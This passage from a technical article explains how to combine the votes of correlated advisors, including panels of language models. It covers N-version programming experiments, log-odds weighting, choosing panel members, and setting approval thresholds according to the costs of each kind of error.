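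Rho and phi take different values for the same pair of advisors. At p = 0.8, a rho of 0.58 corresponds to a phi of about 0.35, so entering 0.58 in the formula for effective votes would overstate the dependence. Li and Hai estimate rho by finding the value at which the normal model matches how often two advisors vote the same way. This method fails for advisors who approve or reject nearly everything.

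The choice of model for how advisors' errors are related can matter as much as the measured correlation. For an infinite panel of advisors with an accuracy of 0.8 and a phi of 1/6, the urn model gives a panel accuracy of 0.938 and the normal model gives 0.936. An infinite panel with the same accuracy and phi reaches only 0.80 if its members all depend on one leader. A designer should check whether many members depend on a single source before relying on a forecast for a larger panel.

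### When large correlated panels still become reliable

The ceiling of 1/phi assumes that the average phi stays constant as the panel grows. Marcus Pivato's *Epistemic Democracy with Correlated Voters* (2017) showed that large groups can still converge on the correct answer if the average covariance between voters becomes small as the group grows. For majority voting with equally accurate advisors, this follows from the variance formula. If the average phi tends to zero, so does the variance of the average vote, and the share of correct votes settles near p, as in Condorcet's theorem.

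Suppose 1,000 advisors belong to 100 independent groups of ten, and everyone in a group votes the same way. Each advisor has a phi of 1 with nine others and 0 with the other 990, so the average phi is 9/999, or about 0.009, and the panel has 100 effective votes. Doubling the number of groups doubles the effective votes, but doubling the size of each group adds none. Similarly, enlarging a network adds effective votes if each advisor influences only a few neighbours, but adds little if all the advisors follow one newspaper or textbook.

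### Twenty-seven programs for one specification

Software engineers have tested whether people who work separately make independent errors. In *N-version programming*, several teams write a program from the same specification, and a computer runs every version on each input and uses the majority's output. The method dates from 1978 and was always expensive, but The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) reports that people have begun experimenting with it again because language models have made programs cheap to write.

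The best-known test is Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Students wrote 27 programs from one specification, nine at the University of Virginia and eighteen at the University of California, Irvine. Each program had to decide from simulated radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. The students were told not to discuss the project with one another. Before admitting a program, Knight and Leveson tested it on 200 random cases, using different cases for each program so that a shared test would not remove the same faults from all of them. They then ran every program on a million random inputs and counted a failure whenever any of its 241 outputs for an input differed from those of a reference program.

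The programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and the average failure rate was 0.0007. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs. If they had failed independently at their individual rates, this would have happened on about 126 inputs. On two inputs, eight of the 27 programs failed.

In one pair of programs, the one from Virginia failed on 323 inputs and the one from Irvine failed on 936, including all of those 323. If the programs failed independently, the expected number of shared failures would be less than one. Phi for this pair is 0.59, the highest value possible given their failure rates.

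Some of the shared failures came from the same misunderstanding. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is correct in exact arithmetic but sometimes fails when a computer rounds. More than one forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees as well as when it is zero. This omission caused 231 failures in one program and 37 in another, and the first program also failed in all 37 cases. Knight and Leveson later found that programs could also fail together because of faults that looked unrelated, sometimes in different parts of the code. Comparing advisors' stated reasons for their errors could miss this kind of dependence, but counting their shared errors would reveal it.

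Voting still helped a great deal. Knight and Leveson's average failure rate for a majority of three programs was 0.00004. Applying the rule for three advisors to their counts gives the same figure. The average pair failed together on about 13 of the million inputs, and the average trio on about 1.1, so a majority of three fails on about 3 × 13 − 2 × 1.1 = 37 inputs. One program fails on about 700 on average, and a majority of three would fail on about one if the programs failed independently. A single program therefore failed nearly twenty times as often as a majority of three, which still failed more than thirty times as often as it would have under independence.

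Panels compare less well with the best programs. No panel could have beaten the six that never failed, and Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001) note in *Modelling software design diversity* that some trios were considerably less reliable than some single programs. The average reliability of all possible trios therefore gives little assurance about a particular trio.

### The dispute over the experiment

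Algirdas Avizienis of the University of California, Los Angeles, a leading proponent of N-version programming, and several of his former students rejected the experiment as a test of the method. They objected to its small programming task, its student programmers and what they considered casual development and inadequate testing. They argued that a rigorous process would have removed most of the faults. They pointed to their own study of six programs in six programming languages, in which they found only one pair of identical faults among the 82 they removed before accepting the programs.

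In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that counting identical faults doesn't test independence, because different faults can make programs fail on the same input. They found no report of a statistical test in the Los Angeles study. They thought its 64-page specification, which prescribed algorithms in detail, left the programmers little room to differ. The programs in Knight and Leveson's own experiment also failed much less often than those in the earlier Los Angeles experiments with published failure rates.

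The strongest evidence in their favour came from a NASA experiment, published as *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*. Its 20 programs came from four universities and, according to Knight and Leveson, from a development process much like the one their critics recommended. The failures were again dependent, which makes it hard to blame the first result on careless development alone. Voting again brought a large improvement, cutting the average failure rate from 0.006 for a single program to 0.0002 for a majority of three. But all of these programs were small, and students wrote them. Knight and Leveson limited their conclusion to the problem they had studied and did not claim that N-version programming never works.

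### Difficult inputs

Even if programmers work in complete isolation, they will tend to fail together when some inputs are harder than others. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, define θ(x) as the proportion of programmers whose program would fail on input x. If two programs come independently from this population, both fail on x with probability θ(x)². Averaging over all inputs gives

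probability that both fail = (average of θ)² + variance of θ.

The first term is the probability that both advisors err if their errors are independent. The second is positive unless θ is the same for practically every input, so advisors who work independently also fail independently only if the inputs are all equally difficult. If e is the average of θ, phi equals the variance of θ divided by e(1 − e).

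Littlewood and colleagues illustrate this with five possible inputs. One of them makes up 99 percent of use and never causes a failure. Each of the other four is rare, but 10 to 70 percent of programmers get it wrong. A randomly chosen program fails with probability 0.0058. If failures were independent, two programs would fail together with probability 0.00003, but the true figure is 0.0037. When one program fails, the second fails too 64 percent of the time.

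Phi therefore depends on the mixture of cases as well as on the advisors. Suppose two advisors each err on 5 percent of easy cases and 35 percent of hard ones, independently within each group. Phi is zero for either group alone but 0.14 for an equal mixture of the two. A test of only similarly difficult cases will make the advisors look more independent than they will be in use.

Eckhardt and Lee doubted that a single correlation coefficient could capture all this, so they worked with the whole distribution of θ. Their condition for a majority to beat a single program on average is Dietrich and Spiekermann's tendency to competence, stated for failure rates. In one of their hypothetical examples, the average program fails with probability 0.0002. If failures were independent, five programs would bring the majority's failure rate below one in a billion. When difficulty varies, it takes seventeen,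 even though no more than a tenth of programmers fail on any one input. In another example, the panel is most reliable with seven programs and gets worse if more are added, because there are some inputs on which most programmers fail.

### Deliberate diversity

Eckhardt and Lee's programmers all come from one population, so they tend to fail on the same inputs. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, allow the versions to come from different methods, such as different programming languages or testing procedures. Methods A and B then have their own difficulty functions, θ_A and θ_B. The probability that a program from A and a program from B both fail is the product of their average failure rates plus the covariance of θ_A and θ_B. If inputs that are hard for one method tend to be easy for the other, the covariance is negative,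 and the two programs fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent.

In a panel of three, the overlap between advisors' errors can change the majority's accuracy even when each advisor's accuracy stays the same. Suppose each advisor errs on 40 percent of the cases in one third of the workload and on 10 percent of the rest, for an overall accuracy of 80 percent. If all three use the same method and find the same third difficult, phi is 0.125 and the majority is right on 86.4 percent of cases. If each uses a different method and finds a different third difficult, phi is −0.06 and the majority is right on 91.8 percent. If their errors were independent, the majority would be right on 89.6 percent.

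Negative correlation is an ambitious goal, but mixing methods can help without it. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* describes Eckhardt and Lee's model as the worst case. More exactly, the rate at which two programs from different methods, A and B, fail together cannot exceed the geometric mean of the rates for two A programs and two B programs. A mixed pair may still not beat two programs from the better method. For majorities of three, Littlewood and Miller found no simple, practical rule for choosing the best mixture.

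Differences in background or working method also don't ensure that advisors find different cases difficult. Knight and Leveson recruited programmers from universities 3,000 miles apart, and in their preliminary analysis every fault that several programs shared appeared in programs from both universities. Deliberate diversity can have drawbacks too. Airbus used diverse software in its A320, but Boeing decided against it for the 777. Littlewood and colleagues explain that separating the teams would have restricted communication between software and system engineers, and Boeing regarded that communication as an important defence against errors in the requirements.

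Checking how often very reliable systems fail together is impractical. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that experiments cannot justify assuming that failures are independent at the reliability life-critical software needs. Littlewood and colleagues calculate that it takes about 4,600 tests without a failure to be 99 percent confident that a system fails at most once in a thousand uses. Two such systems would fail together once in a million uses if they were independent, but confirming that figure directly would take about 4.6 million tests without a joint failure.

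## Choosing members and weighting their votes

After measuring each advisor's accuracy, a designer must decide whom to include and how much each vote should count. The answers are simplest when votes are independent, but correlated errors change some of them.

### When to follow the best advisor alone

Take three independent advisors with accuracies p₁, p₂ and p₃, the first of whom is the best. A majority vote overrules the best advisor only when the other two both disagree. This corrects an error with probability (1 − p₁)p₂p₃, and it replaces a correct verdict with a wrong one with probability p₁(1 − p₂)(1 − p₃). The majority beats the best advisor exactly when the first probability is larger than the second. Dividing both by (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)(1 − p₃) turns this into

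p₁/(1 − p₁) < [p₂/(1 − p₂)] · [p₃/(1 − p₃)].

An advisor who is right with probability p has odds of p/(1 − p) of being right. A majority vote of three advisors is more accurate than the best advisor alone when the best advisor's odds are lower than the product of the other two advisors' odds.

For the earlier panel with accuracies of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.6, the best advisor's odds are 9 and the product is only 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25, so the designer should follow the best advisor instead of the majority, which is right with probability 0.792. For 0.8, 0.7 and 0.7, the best advisor's odds are 4 and the product is about 5.4. Here the majority is right with probability 0.826, which is better than 0.8. If the two weaker advisors are equally good, their odds must exceed the square root of the best one's odds:

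| Accuracy of the best advisor | Accuracy each of the other two must exceed |
|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.604 |
| 0.80 | 0.667 |
| 0.90 | 0.750 |
| 0.95 | 0.813 |
| 0.99 | 0.909 |

The same figures apply when two advisors join a larger panel whose members all have accuracy p. The newcomers can change the decision only when the existing panel is split by one vote. Whatever the panel's size, such a split is p/(1 − p) times as likely to favour the correct answer as the wrong one. Adding the newcomers therefore improves accuracy only if the product of their odds of being correct exceeds the odds for one existing member. Three advisors at 0.8 have a majority accuracy of 0.896. Adding two at 0.7 raises it to 0.908, even though the members' average accuracy falls, while adding two at 0.6 lowers it to 0.869.

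Adding one member to an odd panel makes it even, which is why *Are two better than one* studies additions in pairs. If a coin toss settles ties, adding one advisor to an odd panel of equally accurate members improves it only if the newcomer is more accurate than they are. When members differ in accuracy, Feld and Grofman showed by counterexample that a newcomer doesn't always help, even if they are more accurate than the panel's median member or more accurate than the panel's majority. For example, adding an advisor with accuracy 0.7 to a panel with accuracies of 0.95, 0.6 and 0.6 lowers the panel's accuracy by about one percentage point, because the extra vote sometimes turns a correct two-to-one verdict into a tie.

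### The best weights for independent votes

These losses occur because majority voting counts a weak advisor's vote as much as a strong one's. Bayes' rule shows how much each vote should count. Suppose answers A and B are equally likely beforehand, and each advisor has the same accuracy whichever of them is correct. If A is correct, advisor i votes for A with probability pᵢ. If B is correct, the same advisor votes for A with probability 1 − pᵢ. A vote for A therefore multiplies the odds in favour of A by pᵢ/(1 − pᵢ), and a vote for B divides them by the same number. When votes are independent given the state, these factors multiply across advisors. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, in which each vote has the weight

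wᵢ = ln[pᵢ/(1 − pᵢ)].

Answer A is more probable than B exactly when A's supporters have a larger total weight than B's. Choosing the answer with the larger total is the best possible rule, because it selects the more probable answer for every combination of votes. Nitzan and Paroush published this result in *Optimal Decision Rules in Uncertain Dichotomous Choice Situations* (1982), as did Shapley and Grofman in *Optimizing group judgmental accuracy in the presence of interdependencies* (1984).

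| Accuracy | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 0 | 0.41 | 0.85 | 1.39 | 2.20 | 4.60 |

An advisor with accuracy 0.9 outweighs five opposing advisors with accuracy 0.6, whose weights add up to 2.03, but not six, whose weights add up to 2.43. The stronger advisor is right with probability 0.54 when five disagree and 0.44 when six do. An advisor with accuracy 0.4 has a weight of −0.41, so their vote counts as evidence for the other answer.

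With these weights, weak advisors can improve a panel that they would harm under majority voting. Shapley and Grofman consider two advisors who are each right with probability 0.9 and three who are each right with probability 0.6. The weighted vote follows the two strong advisors when they agree and the majority of the other three when they disagree. It is right with probability 0.927, compared with 0.9 for one strong advisor alone and 0.877 for a simple majority of all five.

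An advisor's weight depends only on that advisor's accuracy, so a designer can calculate it once and use it on any panel of independent advisors. But how much influence that weight gives the advisor depends on who else is voting. An advisor with an accuracy of 0.7 decides every case alone when the other two members have accuracies of 0.55 and 0.60. If the member at 0.55 improves to 0.65, the best rule becomes a simple majority, and the advisor at 0.7 has no more influence than the other two.

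Many different sets of weights produce the same verdicts. With three advisors, all better than chance, the log-odds rule amounts to either following the best one or taking a simple majority, and the condition for three advisors determines which. With five advisors ranked by accuracy, there are only seven distinct rules. *Performance evaluation of some special classes of weighted majority rules* covers every rule that can be optimal for panels of fewer than six. Some of these rules ignore the weakest members and take a simple majority of the rest.

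The derivation assumes that an advisor is equally accurate whichever answer is correct, but this may be false for an overseer. Suppose a reviewer blocks 90 percent of unsafe releases but also 30 percent of safe ones. A vote to block multiplies the odds that the release is unsafe by 0.9/0.3 = 3, while a vote to approve multiplies the odds that it is safe by 0.7/0.1 = 7. This reviewer's votes to approve should therefore count for more than their votes to block. If one answer is more likely beforehand, the weights stay the same, but the less likely answer needs a larger total to win.

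### What survives when accuracies differ

Condorcet's theorem assumes that all advisors are equally accurate, but its conclusion about large panels doesn't require this. *Proving a Distribution-Free Generalization of the Condorcet Jury Theorem* (Owen, Grofman and Feld, 1989) shows that for independent votes the same limits hold when average accuracy replaces p. When the average is exactly one half, the limit of the majority's probability of being right can lie anywhere between 0.39 and 0.61. The upper figure comes from a panel in which just under half of the members are always wrong and the others are almost always right, so the majority is right only if all the others are right at once.

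In small panels, the majority can be wrong more often than right even when the advisors' average accuracy is above 50 percent. Owen and colleagues give the example of one advisor who is always right and two who are right 28 percent of the time. Their average accuracy is 52 percent, but their majority is right only 48 percent of the time. Grofman and colleagues report that this cannot happen when the average is above 52.9 percent.

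Owen and colleagues also worked out which distribution of accuracies makes the majority least accurate for a given average. Unless the average is very close to one half, the worst case is a panel of equally accurate members. Philip Boland proved in 1989 that this holds whenever the average is at least 1/2 + 1/(2n). For example, the panel with accuracies of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.6 has a majority accuracy of 0.792, compared with 0.784 for three advisors at 0.7. Putting the average accuracy into Condorcet's formula usually gives a cautious estimate of how accurate a majority of independent advisors will be, but it does not show whether the majority will beat the best member.

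The convergence result also requires the advisors' average accuracy to stay above one half by some fixed margin as the panel grows. Jacob Paroush pointed out in 1998 that it isn't enough for every advisor to be better than a coin toss. Suppose a designer recruits the best advisors first, and the i-th recruit has accuracy 1/2 + 1/(2i + 2). The first is right with probability 0.75, the second 0.667, and the 99th 0.505. A majority of the first three is right with probability 0.760. This falls to 0.759 with five advisors and to about 0.535 with 10,001, because thousands of near-random votes outweigh the few good ones. Under the log-odds rule, the later recruits would do no harm, since their weights are close to zero.

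Karotkin and Paroush analysed this trade-off between quality and quantity in 2003. Under an earlier formula by Grofman, two panels of independent advisors are about equally accurate if n(p − ½)²/[p(1 − p)] is the same for both. By this measure, if recruiting from a wider pool lowers advisors' accuracy from 0.7 to 0.6, the panel must grow more than fourfold to stay as accurate, for example from nine advisors to 41.

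### Why equal weights often do well

The best weights depend on the advisors' true accuracies, which a designer can only estimate. An advisor who gets all of 20 test cases right has estimated odds of 20 to 0 and therefore an infinite weight, which would let this advisor overrule any number of others. Less extreme records also give unreliable weights. If an advisor has a true accuracy of 0.8, the standard error of the estimated weight is about 0.56 after 20 cases, which is as large as the difference between the correct weights for accuracies of 0.8 and 0.7. After 200 cases, the standard error is about 0.18.

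Bad estimates of advisors' accuracy can make a weighted vote worse than an unweighted one. Suppose three independent advisors each have a true accuracy of 0.7, so their majority is right with probability 0.784. In a test of ten cases, one of them gets nine right and the others get seven each. The estimated weights are 2.20 for the first advisor and 0.85 for each of the others, so the first decides every case, and the panel's accuracy falls to 0.7. Such lucky scores are common, since at least one of three advisors with an accuracy of 0.7 will get nine or more out of ten right 38 percent of the time.

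Equal weights avoid this risk and often reduce accuracy only slightly. A simple majority is the optimal rule if the weakest members who can form a majority outweigh all the others together. *Conditions for the optimality of simple majority decisions in pairwise choice situations* derives the exact conditions, including those under which a majority of only the best members is optimal. Two advisors with accuracy 0.75 and three with accuracy 0.7 meet the condition for a simple majority. Two at 0.8 and three at 0.7 do not, because the two stronger advisors should win when they agree against the other three. But that split is rare, and when it happens both sides are almost equally likely to be right, so using the best weights raises accuracy only from 0.887 to 0.891.

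Equal voting loses more accuracy when advisors' accuracies differ widely. In Shapley and Grofman's panel of two advisors at 0.9 and three at 0.6, a simple majority is five percentage points less accurate than the weighted vote. Removing two of the weak advisors and giving the remaining three equal votes raises accuracy to 0.918, close to the best possible 0.927. When test cases are scarce, a designer can use them to identify and remove clearly weak advisors, then count the others equally.

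### Weights and members when errors are correlated

Log-odds weights count shared evidence more than once. Suppose a panel has one advisor with an accuracy of 0.8 and two copies of an AI system with an accuracy of 0.7, and the copies always give the same verdict. The copies have a combined weight of 1.69 against 1.39 for the better advisor, so they outvote that advisor whenever they disagree, and the panel is right 70 percent of the time. The second copy adds no information, so the correct combined weight is 0.85, and the designer should follow the better advisor.

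Shapley and Grofman suggest dividing such a panel into blocs, so that errors are correlated within each bloc but nearly independent between blocs. Each bloc reaches its own verdict, which is weighted according to the bloc's accuracy. They show that the grouping can matter even when all members are equally accurate. In one example, nine voters belong to three independent districts, and one unidentified voter in each district is certain to be wrong. If each voter's overall accuracy is 0.6, a simple majority of all nine is right with probability 0.886, while a majority of the three district majorities is right with probability 0.905. No set of fixed individual weights does as well as this two-stage vote.

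Correlation also affects which advisors belong on the panel. Suppose a designer wants three members and has five candidates. Three are AI systems that are each right 80 percent of the time and always agree with one another. The other two are independent advisors who are each right 75 percent of the time. A panel of the three AI systems is right 80 percent of the time, no better than any one of them. If the panel instead has one AI system and the two less accurate advisors, its majority vote is right 86.25 percent of the time.

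Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu (2026) tested this idea on language models in *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model*. They first proved that if errors are independent, the k most accurate models form the best panel of size k. When errors are correlated, they propose starting with the most informative model and then repeatedly adding the one whose answers provide the most additional information about the correct answer, given the answers of the models already chosen. They measure this with *mutual information*, the average reduction in uncertainty about one thing from learning another.

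They applied the method to twelve models and 4,183 medical exam questions from the MedMCQA benchmark. For each question, the models judged two statements, one true and one false. Their errors had an average latent correlation of 0.55, with about 0.7 to 0.8 within a family of models and 0.4 to 0.5 between families. The five most accurate models included four from OpenAI. The new method kept two of those and added models from three other developers, some of them less accurate than the models they replaced. Its five models had an error rate of 16.3 percent, against 17.0 percent for the five most accurate. In a similar test on MMLU, a benchmark of exam questions in 57 subjects, the method's panel of six had an error rate of 14.1 percent, against 14.9 percent for the six most accurate models.

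These gains are small, and the gains over the best single model are about as small. In one of the medical runs, the most accurate model had an error rate of 16.9 percent by itself. So on the medical questions, the five most accurate models together did no better than the best one alone, and the more varied panel did slightly better.

Choosing models mainly for their differences didn't work well either. A rival method that penalises models for giving similar answers picked some that were only 66 or 67 percent accurate, and its error rate levelled off at about 17.3 percent. The successful panels combined reasonably accurate models from different families.

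Adding every available model made the results worse. On MMLU, the error rate with all thirteen was about 17.1 percent. Turkmen and colleagues combined votes by looking up which answer had usually been correct when the models had voted the same way before. This method accounts for every kind of correlation, but thirteen models can vote in 8,192 different ways, and there were only about 8,000 earlier examples to learn from, so many combinations had appeared rarely or never.

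### A panel that estimates its own members' accuracy

Rozza, Mambelli and colleagues (2026), in *A Jury, Not an Electorate*, estimated each model's accuracy from the models' pattern of agreement, without any known answers. They first assumed that every model was right 60 percent of the time. They used these accuracies to calculate how probable each candidate answer was on each question, then re-estimated each model's accuracy as the average probability of the answers it gave. They repeated these two steps until the estimates stopped changing, then converted them into log-odds weights adjusted for the number of candidate answers.

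They tested nine small language models, with accuracies from 24 to 75 percent, on 1,560 questions. They also gave the panel more information than a single vote, by sampling eight answers from each model and counting how often each answer appeared:

| Weights | One answer per model | Eight sampled answers per model |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 63.0% | 71.4% |
| Log-odds, from known answers | 73.0% | 76.2% |
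| Log-odds, from agreement alone | 72.3% | 76.9% |

The best single model scored 75.0 percent. Equal votes did much worse, as one would expect with such unequal members. Log-odds weights recovered most of the loss, but with one answer per model the panel still scored below its best member. The panel beat its best member only with the sampled answers, by 2.0 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 0.5 to 3.6). When the best model also got eight samples on the arithmetic problems, the lead fell to 1.6 points.

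Most of that lead came from 120 arithmetic problems, on which the panel scored 79.8 percent and the best overall model 59.8 percent. On the 1,200 questions from the two largest sources, the panel and the best model were almost level. Using the best model for each source would have scored 76.3 percent, nearly as much as the panel, with one model run per question instead of nine. But choosing those models requires known answers for each kind of question, and Rozza and colleagues' method is valuable because it doesn't need them.

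The method assumes that the models err independently once the correct answer is fixed, but the data contradict this. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 10 to 12 percentage points more often than independence would predict. Models with different training histories did so as often as related ones, so choosing models from different families would not have removed the problem in this group. Allowing for shared errors in the weighting slightly lowered accuracy. The panel was also far too confident, giving its chosen answers an average probability of 99.1 percent when only 76.9 percent were right. Counting each model's eight samples as one piece of evidence reduced that average only to 91.7 percent.

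Weights based on agreement can also favor the wrong advisors. With one answer per model, the calculation has a second solution, in which the strongest models receive negative weights and the panel is right about 9 percent of the time. This solution fits the votes better than the one Rozza and colleagues used, and the calculation reached it every time it started from an assumed accuracy of 30 percent instead of 60. A designer who sets weights from agreement therefore needs at least a few cases with known answers to tell which solution the calculation has reached.

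## Setting the vote threshold and reading the margin

A panel that counts every vote equally still needs a rule for how many approvals are enough. A simple majority suits questions where both errors are about equally harmful and both answers are about equally likely beforehand. Many panels face different conditions. For example, releasing unsafe software may do far more harm than delaying a safe release, and nearly all the releases a panel reviews may be safe.

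Suppose a panel accepts or rejects proposals, some good and some bad. Each advisor approves a good proposal with probability p_G and a bad one with the smaller probability p_B. Under a *k-of-n rule*, the panel accepts a proposal if at least k of its n advisors approve. It can make a false acceptance, which lets a bad proposal through, or a false rejection, which blocks a good one. Li and Hai combine the costs of these errors and the frequency of bad proposals in one number, kappa:

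kappa = (probability of bad / probability of good) × (cost of a false acceptance / cost of a false rejection).

If one release in five is unsafe, the odds of an unsafe release are 1 to 4. If releasing it also costs 16 times as much as blocking a safe one, kappa is 4. If only one release in 100 is unsafe, the cost ratio has to be 396 for kappa to be 4. The panel's expected loss is then

loss = Pr(reject | good) + kappa · Pr(accept | bad).

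On this scale, rejecting everything has a loss of 1 and accepting everything has a loss of kappa.

### The best threshold for independent votes

Raising the threshold from k to k + 1 changes the decision only on proposals with exactly k approvals, which the panel now rejects. This helps if those proposals are bad often enough, which means that

Pr(exactly k approvals | good) / Pr(exactly k approvals | bad) < kappa.

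If votes are independent given the state, the ratio on the left is

(p_G/p_B)^k · [(1 − p_G)/(1 − p_B)]^(n − k).

The ratio grows with k, so the best threshold is the smallest k at which it is at least kappa. If the ratio is less than kappa for every k below n, the best threshold is n.

Take five advisors who each approve 80 percent of good proposals and 25 percent of bad ones. The ratio is 0.016 for one approval, 0.19 for two, 2.33 for three, 28 for four and 336 for five. The best threshold is therefore three when kappa is 1, four when kappa is 4 and five when kappa is 30, as the losses confirm:

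| Approvals required | Good proposals accepted | Bad proposals accepted | Loss, kappa = 1 | Loss, kappa = 4 | Loss, kappa = 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | > 99.9% | 76.3% | 0.763 | 3.051 | 22.88 |
| 2 | 99.3% | 36.7% | 0.374 | 1.475 | 11.02 |
| 3 | 94.2% | 10.4% | 0.161 | 0.472 | 3.163 |
| 4 | 73.7% | 1.6% | 0.278 | 0.325 | 0.731 |
| 5 | 32.8% | 0.1% | 0.673 | 0.676 | 0.702 |

When kappa is 30, a majority rule does over three times as much damage as rejecting every proposal. When kappa is low, a permissive rule is better. For example, if the panel is only a first screen and a careful reviewer sees whatever it passes, kappa might be 0.1, and two approvals should be enough.

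A designer rarely knows kappa exactly but may not need to. In this example, four approvals is the best threshold for any kappa between 2.33 and 28. One more approval multiplies the ratio by 12, whatever the panel's size, so kappa has to rise twelvefold to justify raising the threshold by one vote. For 101 such advisors, the best threshold is 54 when kappa is 1 and 56 when kappa is 30. With independent votes, the costs of the two errors matter a great deal for a small panel but very little for a large one.

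Li and Hai also prove that the best threshold never does worse than the average member, even if votes are correlated. If s advisors approve a proposal, exactly s of the n possible thresholds accept it. The average loss across all thresholds therefore equals the average member's loss, and the best threshold does at least as well. In the table, the five losses for kappa = 1 average 0.45, which equals a single advisor's loss (0.2 + 0.25). The proof does not show that the best threshold matches the best member. A designer who misjudges the approval rates may also choose the wrong threshold, and those rates can change with the threshold because advisors who know the rule may vote differently.

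### Hierarchies and polyarchies

In *Committees, hierarchies and polyarchies*, Sah and Stiglitz (1988) compared three ways an organisation can screen projects. In a hierarchy, a project needs approval at every level, so the threshold is all n votes. In a polyarchy, any one member can accept a project, so the threshold is one. A committee can set its threshold anywhere between the two. A stricter threshold accepts fewer bad projects but rejects more good ones.

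Sah and Stiglitz point out that a polyarchy has the same acceptance rule as a committee that requires one approval, but the two can need quite different numbers of reviews. A committee of five that votes all at once always needs five. The same five advisors in a hierarchy stop at the first rejection, after an average of 1.3 reviews for a bad proposal and 3.4 for a good one. In a polyarchy they stop at the first approval, after an average of 1.2 reviews for a good proposal and 3.1 for a bad one. A hierarchy therefore needs few reviews when most proposals are bad.

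A hierarchy rejects more proposals as it gains members, and a polyarchy accepts more. In Li and Hai's model, if they keep growing, the hierarchy eventually rejects every proposal, good or bad, and the polyarchy eventually accepts every one. A designer who enlarges a panel should therefore reconsider the threshold at the same time.

### How shared errors change the threshold

If votes are independent, requiring unanimous approval from the five advisors above lets through only one in a thousand bad proposals. That rises to 3.8 percent if their votes follow the one-factor normal model with a latent correlation of 0.5 in both states. Under this model, when kappa is 4, the best threshold rises from four approvals to five, and the loss is 0.64 instead of the 0.33 that the independence formula predicts. When kappa is 30, even five approvals are not enough, because they are only about 14 times as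 likely for a good proposal as for a bad one. The panel should then reject everything or look for a different kind of evidence.

When votes are correlated, kappa also affects the best threshold for large panels. If votes are independent, the best threshold for a very large panel with these approval rates is about 53 percent of the votes for all three values of kappa. With a latent correlation of 0.6, it is 55 percent when kappa is 1, 84 percent when kappa is 4 and 99 percent when kappa is 30.

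Li and Hai tested whether measuring these correlations leads to better thresholds. They collected 174,384 votes from 28 language models, 20 with open weights and eight accessed through online services. The models approved or rejected items in four tasks, which tested whether evidence supported a claim, whether a mathematical solution was correct, whether a program worked, and whether an answer was true or a common misconception. About half the items in each task were bad. For example, half of the mathematical solutions contained a planted arithmetic error. Each model judged every item four times, once with its most likely answer and three times with some randomness.

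Repeated samples from one model were close to copies of each other, with a median latent correlation of 1.00 and a mean of 0.84. Taking the majority of three samples lowered the average loss by only 0.001. Between models from different families, the average correlation was 0.58 on good items and 0.60 on bad ones. Models from the same family were not clearly more correlated than models from different families once Li and Hai adjusted for task and ability. Turkmen and colleagues had found much stronger correlation within families, so a designer should measure it for the models they plan to use.

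Li and Hai then estimated approval rates and correlations on half of the items, used them to choose thresholds, and measured the resulting losses on the other half. The panels had three to nine members and kappa ranged from 0.25 to 4. With losses multiplied by 100, the averages were:

| How the threshold was chosen | Average loss |
|---|---|
| Simple majority | 60.25 |
| From costs and approval rates, assuming independence | 52.50 |
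| From costs, approval rates and correlations | 50.77 |

Using costs and approval rates gained 7.75 points (95 percent confidence interval 6.34 to 8.86), and modelling correlation added 1.73 (0.68 to 2.33). About four fifths of the improvement therefore came from information that is fairly easy to collect. A designer with little data should start with approval rates and kappa, and estimate correlations later. The measured correlations also improved forecasts of a panel's performance, reducing the typical error in predicted loss from 0.193 under independence to 0.088.

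Altogether, the loss was only 15.7 percent lower than under majority voting. The reduction was only 2 percent for panels made of repeated samples from one model, where every threshold gives nearly the same verdicts, and about 20 percent for the other panels. Increasing the panel from three models to 25 lowered the average loss on three of the four tasks but raised it on mathematics, from 0.895 to 0.921.

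The models in this test had to answer with one word, without reasoning first. When Li and Hai let 11 of the open models reason step by step, the estimated correlation on bad items fell in all four tasks, by 0.13 to 0.36, although the fall in mathematics could be due to chance. For the eight models from online services, Li and Hai could measure the change on only two tasks and found no clear difference. The test items came from the same four benchmarks as the items used for estimation, so the results may not apply to a panel whose cases change over time.

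### How much a given margin proves

Once the votes are in, the panel's overall accuracy is no longer the best guide to whether a particular verdict is right. Suppose n independent advisors each have accuracy p in both states, the two answers are equally likely beforehand, and h advisors vote for answer A. As with the log-odds weights, each vote for A multiplies the odds in its favour by p/(1 − p), and each vote for B divides them by the same number. The odds that A is correct are therefore

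[p/(1 − p)]^(2h − n).

The exponent is the margin, the number of votes for A minus the number for B. For a given margin, the size of the panel makes no difference, so a vote of 8 to 6 is as convincing as 2 to 0 or 51 to 49.

| Accuracy of each advisor | Margin 1 | Margin 2 | Margin 3 | Margin 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.600 | 0.692 | 0.771 | 0.884 |
| 0.7 | 0.700 | 0.845 | 0.927 | 0.986 |
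| 0.8 | 0.800 | 0.941 | 0.985 | 0.999 |

A verdict with a margin of one vote is only as reliable as a single advisor. Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026), in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, give the example of 14 advisors, each with an accuracy of 0.7. Before the vote, their majority has a 0.938 probability of being right, if a coin toss settles ties. After a vote of 8 to 6, the probability is 0.845, so people are right to trust the panel less when they see a narrow split.

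If the answers are not equally likely beforehand, the reader should multiply these odds by the prior odds. If advisors approve good proposals and reject bad ones at different rates, the reader should use the ratio for k approvals instead of the margin. Both calculations assume independent votes. When errors are correlated, a wide margin is usually weaker evidence than the formula implies.

### When unanimity is suspicious

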